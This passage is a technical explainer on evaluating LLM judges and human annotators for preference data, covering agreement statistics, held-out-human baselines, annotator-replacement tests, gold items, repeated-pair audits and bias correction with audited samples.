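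GPT-4 is now obsolete, but researchers still make the same kind of comparison. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three human experts. The models and experts scored the same 1,994 answers against reference answers, and the average Cohen's kappa between two experts was 0.801. The paper classed a model as "human-like" if its average kappa with the experts was within one standard deviation of the experts' own average, and 23 models qualified. This cutoff is rough because three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers.

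Another four models agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Han and colleagues call these models "super-consistent" and warn that they may be more reliable than people or may oversimplify their judgements. We can't tell which from the higher agreement alone. If 60% of people prefer one response in every pair, two people agree 52% of the time, but a model that always picks the popular response agrees with each person 60% of the time on average. Predicting what most people like is useful, but the 40% who prefer the other response haven't made an error.

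### Why the majority label favours the model

Both of those comparisons measured the model's agreement with one person at a time. Many studies instead measure its agreement with the majority label and report that alongside the agreement rate between individual people. This makes the model look better than it is.

Suppose three people and a model are each right on 80% of two-way choices, and their errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. The majority of the three people is right more often than any one of them:

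$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The model therefore matches the majority label on $0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 = 74\%$ of pairs. It appears to be six percentage points more accurate than the humans, although it is exactly as accurate as each of them. A model that was right on only 73% of pairs would match the majority on 68% and appear as accurate as the humans.

For a fair comparison, a human needs the same advantage. A fourth person with 80% accuracy would also match the majority of the other three on 74% of pairs. This score, which compares one person's labels with the pooled labels of everyone else, is called the held-out-human baseline. The person's own label has to stay out of the pool, because scoring one of the original three against a majority that includes their own vote raises their score to 84% and makes the model look worse than it is.

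Without such a baseline, a model's agreement with the majority is hard to interpret. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual people also disagree with the majority, and that how often they disagree depends on the task.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) had 288 people judge arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person saw ten pairs from a pool of 50 and picked the more persuasive argument in each. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. GPT-5-mini matched the majority label on 72.0% of pairs.

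The 16-point gap overstates the model's lead over a single participant, because the model was compared with majority labels that each combined about 58 judgements. The published figures allow an estimate of how often one participant would have matched those labels. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, 56% agreement implies a split of about 67 to 33, so one person would match the majority about 67% of the time. If half the pairs split evenly and the other half split about 75 to 25, the figure would be 62%. The model's lead is therefore closer to five to ten points. Its 72% also has a margin of error of about 12 points either way because there were only 50 pairs, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5-mini represents the majority better than a single participant does.

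### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the held-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

The researcher removes one annotator, $j$, and checks who is closer to the remaining annotators, the model or the person removed. For categorical labels, the model's score on item $i$ is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model:

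$$S(f, x_i, j) = \frac{1}{|H_i| - 1} \sum_{k \in H_i,\, k \neq j} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = h_k(x_i)\}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's label, $h_k(x_i)$ is annotator $k$'s label and $H_i$ is the set of people who labelled the item. The removed annotator gets a score the same way. Suppose the remaining three people chose A, A and B. If the model chose A and the removed annotator chose B, the model scores 2/3 and the annotator 1/3, so the model wins the item. If both chose A, they tie and both get credit.

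Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. The model beats annotator $j$ if a t-test shows that

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.20 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled but not expert, and 0.10 when they are crowd workers. The researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator, corrects for running several related tests, and lets the model replace human annotators if it beats at least half of them.

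Calderon and colleagues tested six models, each with four prompting methods, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one of the 24 combinations of model and prompting method passed. This is a lenient way to count, since only one combination had to pass.

The margin is also generous for two-way choices. Take three annotators who are each right 80% of the time. A pair affects the result only if the two remaining annotators agree, because otherwise the model and the removed annotator both score 1/2. The removed annotator matches an agreeing pair of colleagues on $0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 52\%$ of all items. A model with accuracy $q$ does so on $0.64q + 0.04(1-q)$ of them, so it trails by

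$$0.52 - 0.64q - 0.04(1 - q) = 0.6\,(0.8 - q)$$

With a margin of 0.10, this shortfall is small enough for any model with an accuracy above 63%. With the experts' margin of 0.20, even a coin toss qualifies, because its shortfall is 0.18. A coin toss would usually fail on 100 pairs, which are too few to confirm that its shortfall is below the margin, but it would usually pass on several thousand. Collecting more data would therefore make this bad annotator more likely to pass, when it should make passing less likely.

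To compare models with each other, Calderon and colleagues average $\rho_j^f$ over the annotators and call the result the advantage probability. Bamberger and colleagues report 0.841 for GPT-5-mini, which means the model did at least as well as a removed participant 84.1% of the time. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that only matched a typical participant would score above 0.5. Two participants disagreed on 44% of pairs, and each should be closer to the rest of the group on about half of those. Another participant from the same group would therefore lose on about 22% of pairs and score about 0.78. A coin flip would score about 0.67. GPT-5-mini was also ahead of a typical participant on this measure, but by about 0.06 rather than the 0.34 that a benchmark of 0.5 would give.

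### Replacing one label at a time

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the model with named individuals, each of whom must have labelled a reasonable number of items. Preference datasets often don't meet this condition, because many annotators contribute only a few judgements each, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for such data. It requires at least three human labels per item, but any annotator can provide them.

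The test is a bootstrap, and each round has five steps:

1. Draw as many items as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement.
2. For each drawn item, pick $k$ of its human labels at random. The default is three.
3. Make a copy of this panel of labels and replace one of them, at random, with the model's label.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha across all the human panels ($R_h$) and across all the mixed panels ($R_m$).
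5. Calculate $R_m - R_h + \varepsilon$, the change in alpha plus a margin.

The model passes if the fifth percentile of the results is above zero, which means alpha stays within the margin in about 95% of rounds. Omar and colleagues ran 300 rounds for each model and dataset.

The margin depends on how much the people themselves disagree:

$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - R_h)$$

With the default $c = 0.1$, the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%. The fraction $k_c/k$ equals 1 for panels of three and shrinks for larger panels, where replacing one label changes alpha less.

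For the three annotators with 80% accuracy, alpha is 0.36 if the two responses win equally often. The margin is $0.1 \times 0.64 = 0.064$, so the limit is $0.36 - 0.064 = 0.296$. Replacing one of the three with another annotator of the same accuracy leaves alpha unchanged. Using a model with 72% accuracy instead lowers alpha to exactly the limit, and using a coin lowers it to 0.12. A model somewhat less accurate than the people can therefore also pass AltRA-Test, but its limit of 72% accuracy is much stricter than 63%, and more data would not help a coin pass.

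Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data with known correct labels. With 200 items and four possible labels, it passed 98% of the models more accurate than the simulated people and about 1% of the less accurate ones. With two possible labels, it passed only 82% of the more accurate models. Omar and colleagues suggest that about 100 items are often enough, but a developer with two-way preference labels should plan for more.

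### Pass rates on 20 datasets

The team then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. Not every model accepts every kind of input, which left 201 combinations of model and dataset. Models that reasoned step by step before answering passed in 71 of them, or 35.3%. The number rose to 95, or 47.3%, when each model used whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best for it.

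Picking the best prompt after seeing the results gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. A fairer figure is 83 of 201, because it comes from giving each model three different prompts and taking its most common label, with no prompt picked afterward.

Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every text model passed at assigning star ratings to restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating the intensity of loneliness. On the loneliness task, the human annotators had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of their labels with a model's reduced it to between 0.18 and 0.61. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that passes on one task will pass on another.

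One dataset, CIFAR-10H, had an answer key, taken from the original CIFAR-10 dataset. People sorted small photographs into ten categories and were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people are nearly always right, but preference labels are a much harder case.

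The two tests also disagree fairly often, giving different verdicts in 26 of 94 cases across nine datasets where both apply. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test. Neither dataset had an answer key, so we can't tell which verdicts were right.

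### Results on preference data

Five of the 20 datasets record which of two outputs people preferred. Replacing one human label with that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that passed on the most datasets, had little effect on alpha in any of them:

| Dataset | What people compared | Alpha, humans only | Alpha with one label from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Texts | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| T2I-DPO | Generated images | 0.12 | 0.14 |
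| Vibe-Arena | Web landing pages | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| T2V-Preference | Generated videos | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| TTS-Preference | Synthetic speech | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Alpha rose slightly in every row, but in the last two the people hardly agreed to begin with, so a model could not have lowered alpha much. In simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when human alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05.

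Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which corresponds to 60% agreement on balanced two-way choices. The summarisation researchers of 2020, at 0.46, would easily meet this threshold, and Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers, at 0.26, would narrowly meet it. The plastics study, at 0.118, would fall short. If people share no preference, the model has none to preserve, and passing the test means only that replacing a person with the model makes little difference.

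MultiPref is the only one of the five above the recommended minimum. In a panel of two people and a model, two of the three pairs of labels include the model's, so an increase in alpha from 0.28 to 0.33 implies an alpha of about 0.36 between Gemini and one person, compared with 0.28 between two people. Both GPT-5.6 models instead lowered the panel's alpha to 0.24, and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 0.12.

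A higher alpha can also mean that the model agrees with the largest group. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from two groups with different views. A model that followed the larger group often passed, sometimes even when it was noisier than the human annotators, while a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed when that group was heavily outnumbered.

In the chatbot safety data, where 123 people each labelled every conversation, four models passed the test against the whole pool. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed narrowly among Latinx annotators, and a model that takes 13 tests is more likely to fail at least one by chance. Still, a developer who wants labels that represent several groups should run the test separately in each.

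### Models' apparent advantage on contested items

A new annotator can appear to do better than the others on the items they dispute most, even if it is no better than they are. Some studies report that models have this advantage over people. If true, this would be convenient, because developers most need help with those items.

The same three people and a fourth annotator, all with 80% accuracy, show how this happens:

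| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Two of the three people agree | Fourth annotator matches their majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 100% | 79% |
| Split two to one | 48% | 33% | 68% |
| All | 100% | 68% | 74% |

The fourth annotator seems to be twice as good as the three people on the split pairs, but worse than them on the unanimous pairs. Both differences come from sorting the pairs by whether the three people agreed. Their agreement with each other has to be low on pairs selected for their disagreement, whereas the selection didn't use the fourth annotator's labels.

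*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three software engineering datasets. The data are ratings rather than preference pairs, but the statistics work the same way. Three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six rated each of 400 commit messages (notes programmers attach to code changes), and nine rated each of 124 code snippets for readability. The pooled label was the median rating. The paper re-examined the best model from each original study.

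They began with the raw gap, which is the humans' alpha with each other minus the model's alpha with the pooled label. A negative gap favours the model. They then calculated a matched gap, which replaces the humans' alpha with each other by a held-out-human baseline:

$$\text{matched gap} = \alpha(\text{held-out human, median of the others}) - \alpha(\text{model, pooled label})$$

Each person takes a turn as the held-out human. The table shows the results for contested items, which are code summaries whose three raters all gave different ratings and commit messages whose six ratings spanned at least two points.

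| Contested items | Humans with each other | Held-out human with the others | Model with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 commit messages, how well they explain the reason for a change | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 23 summaries of Java code, adequacy of content | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 68 summaries of Python code, adequacy of content | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.41 |

On the commit messages, GPT-4's lead falls from 0.24 to 0.06 with the matched baseline and is no longer statistically significant. Most of the original lead came from comparing the model with a median but the humans with one another.

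The remaining lead could come from how the items were selected, so the team added a split-panel control. Three of the six raters determined which messages were contested, and the other three supplied both the human baseline and the pooled label. GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 across all 20 possible splits. But it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when the team compared its ratings with individual people's, so the controls haven't ruled out a slight advantage.

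The matched baseline made no difference for the code summaries. Holding out one of the three raters leaves two, who always disagree on these items, and three raters are too few for a split panel. The team instead used a human-only control, in which one rater took the model's place and a summary counted as contested if the other two disagreed. This rater led the others by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Since a human rater can show a larger lead than the model did, the model's lead is not evidence that it judges better than people do.

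Across all items, contested or not, each of the original models scored below the held-out-human baseline on every criterion, although the shortfall was not significant for code readability and was only 0.03 for the reasons in commit messages. On the contested commit messages, the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.50 and 0.56, well above the 0.40 that humans scored with each other but still slightly below the 0.57 of a held-out human.

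### Errors that people and the model share

Held-out baselines and selection controls make the comparison between the model and human annotators fair, but the comparison still treats human labels as the standard. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test, like any test based on human labels, cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators.

In a simulation, each item had a tempting wrong answer, which annotators chose in half of their errors. When the people and the model were both prone to choosing it, every model that was more accurate than the people passed the test. That fell to 91% when only the people were prone to it, so a more accurate model was slightly less likely to pass if it didn't share the people's tendency to make that mistake.

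The penalty can be much larger if the people all make the same mistake. Suppose that on 15% of pairs everyone prefers a response with a dead link to an honest one, and that on the rest each person is independently right 80% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 68% and their alpha is about 0.46. A model that judges pairs the same way also has 68% accuracy, leaves alpha unchanged, and passes AltRA-Test given enough data. A model that checks the links but is otherwise no better has 83% accuracy, yet it fails. It disagrees with everyone on 15% of pairs, which lowers alpha to about 0.26, a drop far larger than the margin of 0.054. It would fail even if the dead links affected only 5% of pairs.

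## Auditing annotators with known answers and repeated items

The model that checks links fails AltRA-Test because the test's only standard is the human labels. If the developer had also planted 100 pairs with one dead link each and recorded which response was honest, every human annotator would have scored zero on them and the model would have scored 100%. Such items, whose answers the developer treats as known, are called gold items.

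Gold items can expose errors even when annotators agree almost perfectly. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, judged whether entries in two databases describe the same thing. An entry for the film *The Fast and the Furious*, for example, doesn't match one for the whole film series. They labelled 102 pairs separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.902, which is above even the stricter of Krippendorff's thresholds. Their pooled judgements matched the answer key on all 50 matching pairs, but failed to reject 9 of the 52 pairs that didn't match. This wasn't a preference task, but a developer who measures only agreement can miss the same kind of error.

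A developer can often write an answer key for at least some preference pairs, and an annotator who gets those pairs wrong has made mistakes, regardless of how other annotators labeled them.

### Where the answers come from

The most reliable answer keys come from questions with checkable answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems. GPT-4o answered each one several times, and if some answers were right and others wrong, the team paired a right one with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, an annotator can't easily pick the winner by style. The automatic checker sometimes rejected right answers because of their formatting, so a second model also graded the answers, and the team discarded those on which the two graders disagreed. This left 350 pairs.

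An annotator sees each JudgeBench pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets no credit if its two answers conflict. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, not the 50% that Tan and colleagues show as the chance level. In early 2025, two models that are now obsolete, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9% and 64.3%.

Keys can vary in strength even within one benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected 1,865 items, most of which ask for the best of four responses:

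| Subset | Items | Where the key comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | A majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies written rules, then people check every item |
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree, and people check a sample |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
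| Ties | 102 | The team wrote questions with several right answers |

A program that looks for the letter u is almost never wrong. The factuality key can be wrong if the two models behind it share a misconception. The ties subset has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to which red and green are equally good answers. On these questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The highest-scoring model in the published results averaged 84.1% across the six subsets, but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

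When nothing about a response is checkable, a developer can deliberately make one response worse. The focus subset uses a method from an earlier benchmark, LLMBar. A language model changes the prompt slightly, for instance from a request for a poem about autumn to a request for one about spring, and then answers the changed prompt. The answer may be well written, but it doesn't fit the original request. These pairs test whether annotators read the prompt or merely favor polished writing. Tan and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.0% on LLMBar's natural pairs and 72.2% on its adversarial ones.

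Experts can also write the answer key, usually by labelling items separately and then discussing their differences. This extends gold items to subjects that no program can check, such as whether a response to someone in distress endorses that person's version of events. But annotators are then measured against the experts' judgement rather than a fact. The experts also need to review every item in the sample. If they review only the items on which a human and a model disagree, they miss the errors that both made.

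The cheapest source is a reward model. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, estimate the probability $\hat{P}$ that people prefer the first response in each pair, and then rank the pairs by certainty:

$$c(s) = \left|\hat{P}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The pairs at the top of the ranking become the gold items, ideally after experts have reviewed them. On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. This is good evidence that those pairs have a clear favourite, but weaker evidence that the favourite is the better response. For example, a reward model trained on labels from crowd workers who like dead links could be very confident in the wrong response when a pair contains one.

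### Human and model scores on the same gold items

Researchers often publish model scores on gold items, but it's harder to find studies that test people and current models on the same ones. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, did so for messages that AI agents write on a user's behalf. Crowd workers marked whether each message leaked private information and whether it omitted something the task needed. The researchers carefully labelled 60 of the messages themselves and used their own labels as the key. These are labels on single responses rather than preferences. Agreement with the key, measured by Cohen's kappa, was:

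| Annotator | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the crowd workers | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Four models, average | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Best of the four models | 0.59 (GPT-5.5) | 0.38 (GPT-5.4-mini) |

The crowd scored higher than the models, but it had two advantages. Its score is based on the majority vote of at least three people, whereas each model answered alone. The crowd workers could also revise their labels after reading an AI-written comparison of the two messages' contents. However, they never saw the agent's searches and stored memories, which made omissions hard to spot.

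Sixty messages are also too few to distinguish the crowd's score from the best model's. At this sample size, a kappa of 0.62 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, and the gap between the crowd and GPT-5.5 on leaks is 0.03.

Gold sets are often small, which makes accuracy estimates imprecise. An annotator who gets 45 of 50 gold items right scores 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. The same score on 500 items narrows the interval to between 87% and 92%. A developer who sets a pass mark of 85% can't be confident that an annotator who scored 90% on 50 items has a true accuracy above it.

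Comparing two annotators takes fewer items if both label the same ones. Suppose a human gets 170 of 200 gold items right and a model gets 180. Their separate confidence intervals overlap, which might suggest that the comparison is inconclusive. Whether it really is depends on how often they differ:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 166 | 150 |
| Only the model right | 14 | 30 |
| Only the human right | 4 | 20 |
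| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

McNemar's test uses only the items on which exactly one of the two was right, because the items on which both were right or both wrong can't show who is better. If the human and the model were equally accurate, each item used in the test would be as likely to favour one as the other. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would then come up only about 3% of the time, so 14 to 4 in the model's favour is fairly good evidence that the model is better. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would come up about 20% of the time, which is too often for it to be good evidence. A study that compares people with a model should therefore publish this table, or the labels themselves, as well as the two scores.

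### Checking ordinary pairs against an expert

Gold items cover only part of an annotator's work. To check the rest, a company can have an expert relabel a random sample of ordinary pairs and count how often the labels match. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows why this method works poorly for preference data.

In the model of careful and careless annotators that Liu and colleagues use, $\eta$ is the probability that an annotator attends to a pair instead of flipping a coin. Let $p$ be the probability that a careful annotator favours the first response, and $p_e$ the probability that the expert does. Then the annotator matches the expert with probability

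$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

with $c$ averaged over the pairs. It measures how clear the pairs are to both people. If both would favour the same response with probability 0.7, $c$ is $4 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. An annotator who attends to every pair then matches the expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin every time matches 50% of the time.

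Telling those two annotators apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 420 audited pairs. But few annotators guess at random on every pair, so a company is more likely to want to catch someone who attends to only 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest. That person would match the expert 56.4% of the time, and distinguishing that rate from 58% takes about 10,000 pairs.

Far fewer pairs are needed when the better response is clearer. If both people favour the same response with probability 0.95, $c$ rises to 0.81, the two match rates become 82% and 90%, and about 190 pairs are enough. If the expert tends to prefer the opposite response, $c$ is negative. With $p = 0.7$ and $p_e = 0.3$, the careful annotator matches the expert only 42% of the time and scores lower than the coin flipper.

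Counting matches may not be the best way to use an audit, so Liu and colleagues also worked out a limit on how well any method could do. An audit can clear a careless annotator or accuse a careful one. For $n$ audited pairs, the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-nD}$$

where $D$ measures how different careful and careless labels look on average. It's small when most pairs are close. Using estimated preference probabilities, they found that the PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets would need between 100 and 500 audited pairs per annotator to bring this limit down to a reasonable level. The Skywork dataset would need far fewer, because most of its pairs have a clear favourite.

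The 100 to 500 figure comes from a formula rather than a trial with experts. The formula assumes the auditor knows what share of the population prefers each response, so a real audit would probably need more pairs. Even with the formula's figure, a weekly audit of annotators who label 1,000 pairs a week would mean re-examining several hundred pairs for each of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with enough experts for this could have them label the data instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

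### Showing the same pair twice

Their alternative is to compare annotators with themselves. The company hides some duplicates among an annotator's pairs and checks whether the second label matches the first. This removes the difference in taste between the annotator and the expert, which is what made the expert audit so uninformative. The probability of a match becomes

$$P(\text{same label}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,(1 - \delta)}{2}$$

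Here $\delta$ is the share of pairs on which a careful annotator in effect guesses afresh, since even careful people sometimes change their minds. If $\delta$ is 0.1, an annotator who always attends gives the same label both times on 95% of repeated pairs, one who attends to 80% of pairs does so on 86%, and a coin flipper on 50%. Telling the first two apart takes about 110 repeated pairs, compared with 10,000 pairs for the expert audit. The repeat check is more informative than counting matches with an expert when $1 - \delta$ is larger than $c$, which is likely if most pairs are close.

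But the formula contains only the product $\eta(1-\delta)$, so a repeat check can't separate inattention from unstable preferences. The ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same side 68% of the time, which makes the product 0.36. They may have read every pair carefully and often changed their minds, or had perfectly stable preferences and attended to only 36% of pairs. (Unstable answers may also mean that a pair has no correct label.)

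The repeated-item check also depends on careless annotators choosing at random. An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either one will never contradict themselves, and neither will one who remembers the first label and copies it.

A deterministic model returns the same label every time it gets the same input, so it scores 100% on repeated pairs even if every label is wrong. Swapping the order of the responses makes the check more demanding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) did this on LLMBar, where the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts and MiniMax models changed between 12% and 15%. Since each LLMBar pair has one right answer, a changed verdict means the model was wrong in one of the two orders. A model that changes 14.7% of its verdicts can therefore be right at most 92.7% of the time across both orders.

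Consistency on repeated items gives an upper bound on accuracy but no lower bound. Qwen3-1.7B gave the same verdict on 68% of pairs regardless of which response came first, but its accuracy was only 46%.

### The golden-questions experiment

Gold items can reveal the consistent mistakes that repeated pairs miss, provided annotators treat them like any other pair. The golden-questions study gives two criteria for choosing gold items. They should have a near-certain answer, because if careful people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't indicate carelessness. They should also look like ordinary pairs, so that annotators don't make a special effort on them.

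Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people through the online platform Prolific. Each compared nine pairs of responses to risky requests and chose the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold items, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. For 45 participants, the gold items looked like the other pairs. The other 45 saw the same two gold items with an added instruction, such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys.

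| Gold items | Accuracy on other pairs, passed both | Accuracy on other pairs, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11 points |
| Carried an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold items that look ordinary are better at picking out good annotators. Their result is weak evidence for this. The observed difference between the two gaps was four points, but with 45 participants each answering only seven other questions, its standard error is about five points even under the most favourable split into passes and failures. The instructions also asked people to select a response chosen at random, which was sometimes the less safe one. Someone who read both responses and kept to the original task would then have failed the check.

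Bonuses also make it harder to reduce uncertainty by adding gold items. If annotators worked equally hard whatever the company did, the risk of misjudging them would fall exponentially as the number of gold items $n$ grew. But a self-interested annotator who knows that a long test is reliable can save effort by staying just above the pass mark, which keeps the result uncertain. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, so going from 100 gold items to 400 reduces it by a factor of about 2.3. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that the company's loss from not observing effort directly shrinks at the same rate. If pay rises steadily with the score instead of jumping at a pass mark, the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$. Both results assume that annotators are risk-averse and weigh effort against money rationally,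 and neither study compared the payment schemes on real workers.

### From gold items to ordinary pairs

A developer usually cares about an annotator's accuracy on gold items only as a guide to their accuracy on the other pairs. This guide is least reliable when the gold items are much clearer than the rest. Suppose an annotator gets 90% of very clear items right. If careful people always get these right, the score implies that the annotator attended to 80% of them and guessed correctly on half of the others. This is a useful measure of attention, but the developer can't infer from it how well the same person would choose between two competent essays.

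The golden-questions experiment included no close pairs. The seven other pairs were clear too, because the team kept only pairs on which a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 0.9. The 11-point difference therefore shows only that people who fail very clear items also do worse on fairly clear ones.

Skill also varies by subject. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on maths but 61.9% on precise instructions. Tan and colleagues found that models judged JudgeBench answers about as accurately overall as they solved the problems themselves, but that the two accuracies differed in particular subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems, yet picked the right solution from a pair only 64% of the time. A developer who wants to know how well an annotator judges code needs gold items that require judging code.

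Annotators may also recognise gold items. If a company has only a few, it must show the same ones to many annotators, who can tell each other which items are gold. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold items. A model has an equivalent problem when its training data contains the benchmark. Tan and colleagues suspect this is why the best reward models scored up to 97% on the reasoning questions in the original RewardBench, but only 64% on JudgeBench.

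Errors in the answer key distort scores in two ways. If 5% of the answers in a two-way key are wrong at random, an annotator with 90% accuracy will score about 86%. Random errors like these lower every competent annotator's score but rarely change the ranking. The distortion is worse when an annotator shares the key's mistakes. Suppose a model writes the "wrong" response by changing a request for a vegetarian recipe to one for a vegan recipe and answering that instead. The vegan recipe is still a good answer to the original request, but an annotator who says so will score lower than one who makes the same mistake as the key.

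A model that helps to build the gold set can score too high or too low on it. A reward model that selects the pairs it is most sure of, and supplies their labels, will score 100% on them. Other models trained on similar data will probably do well too, so comparing them with human annotators on those pairs would be unfair to the humans. JudgeBench is biased against the model that wrote its answers, because it consists of questions which that model answered inconsistently. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%.

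Even a fair gold score may not predict how useful an annotator's labels will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse assistants when developers used them for training. RewardBench 2 was partly meant to fix this, and its scores do track how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. But Malik and colleagues found that a high score did not guarantee good results in training an assistant, which could be much worse when the reward model and the assistant came from different model families.

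Gold items are therefore better for rejecting annotators than for certifying them. Anyone who fails clear, correctly keyed items should not be labelling data, but an annotator can pass and still be poor at close pairs. To estimate accuracy on ordinary pairs, a developer has to sample some of them at random and have experts judge them, even though many will be hard to settle.

### Correcting many model labels with a few audited ones

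A random audited sample can also correct results based on a much larger number of model labels. These results need correcting because a model's errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose a model judges whether responses are acceptable. Let $q_1$ be the share of acceptable responses that it accepts and $q_0$ the share of unacceptable ones that it rejects. If the true share of acceptable responses is $\theta$, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the model will on average report

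$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.8$, an assistant that is acceptable 30% of the time scores 41%, and one that is acceptable 90% of the time scores 83%. Collecting more model labels makes these scores more precise, but they remain too high for the weak assistant and too low for the strong one.

A judge can even rank assistants in reverse order of accuracy. For example, a judge might answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while several assistants answer all of those and some of the others correctly. The judge marks each extra right answer as an error because it contradicts the judge's own answer, so the best assistant gets the lowest score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this happens whenever the assistants are strictly better than the judge in this way. They also show that a judge that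 agrees with the ground truth 85% of the time can still misstate an assistant's score by up to 15 percentage points in either direction.

The standard correction, called prediction-powered inference, measures the model's bias on the audited sample and subtracts it:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the model's label and $s$ is the expert's, each coded as 0 or 1. The first sum covers the $N$ items that only the model labelled, and the second covers the $n$ items that both labelled.

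Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new assistant beats an old one. A model labels 10,000 pairs and picks the new assistant in 70% of them. Experts label a separate random sample of 200 pairs and pick the new assistant in 60%, while the model picks it in 68% of the same 200. The model's rate is eight points too high on this sample, so subtracting eight points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

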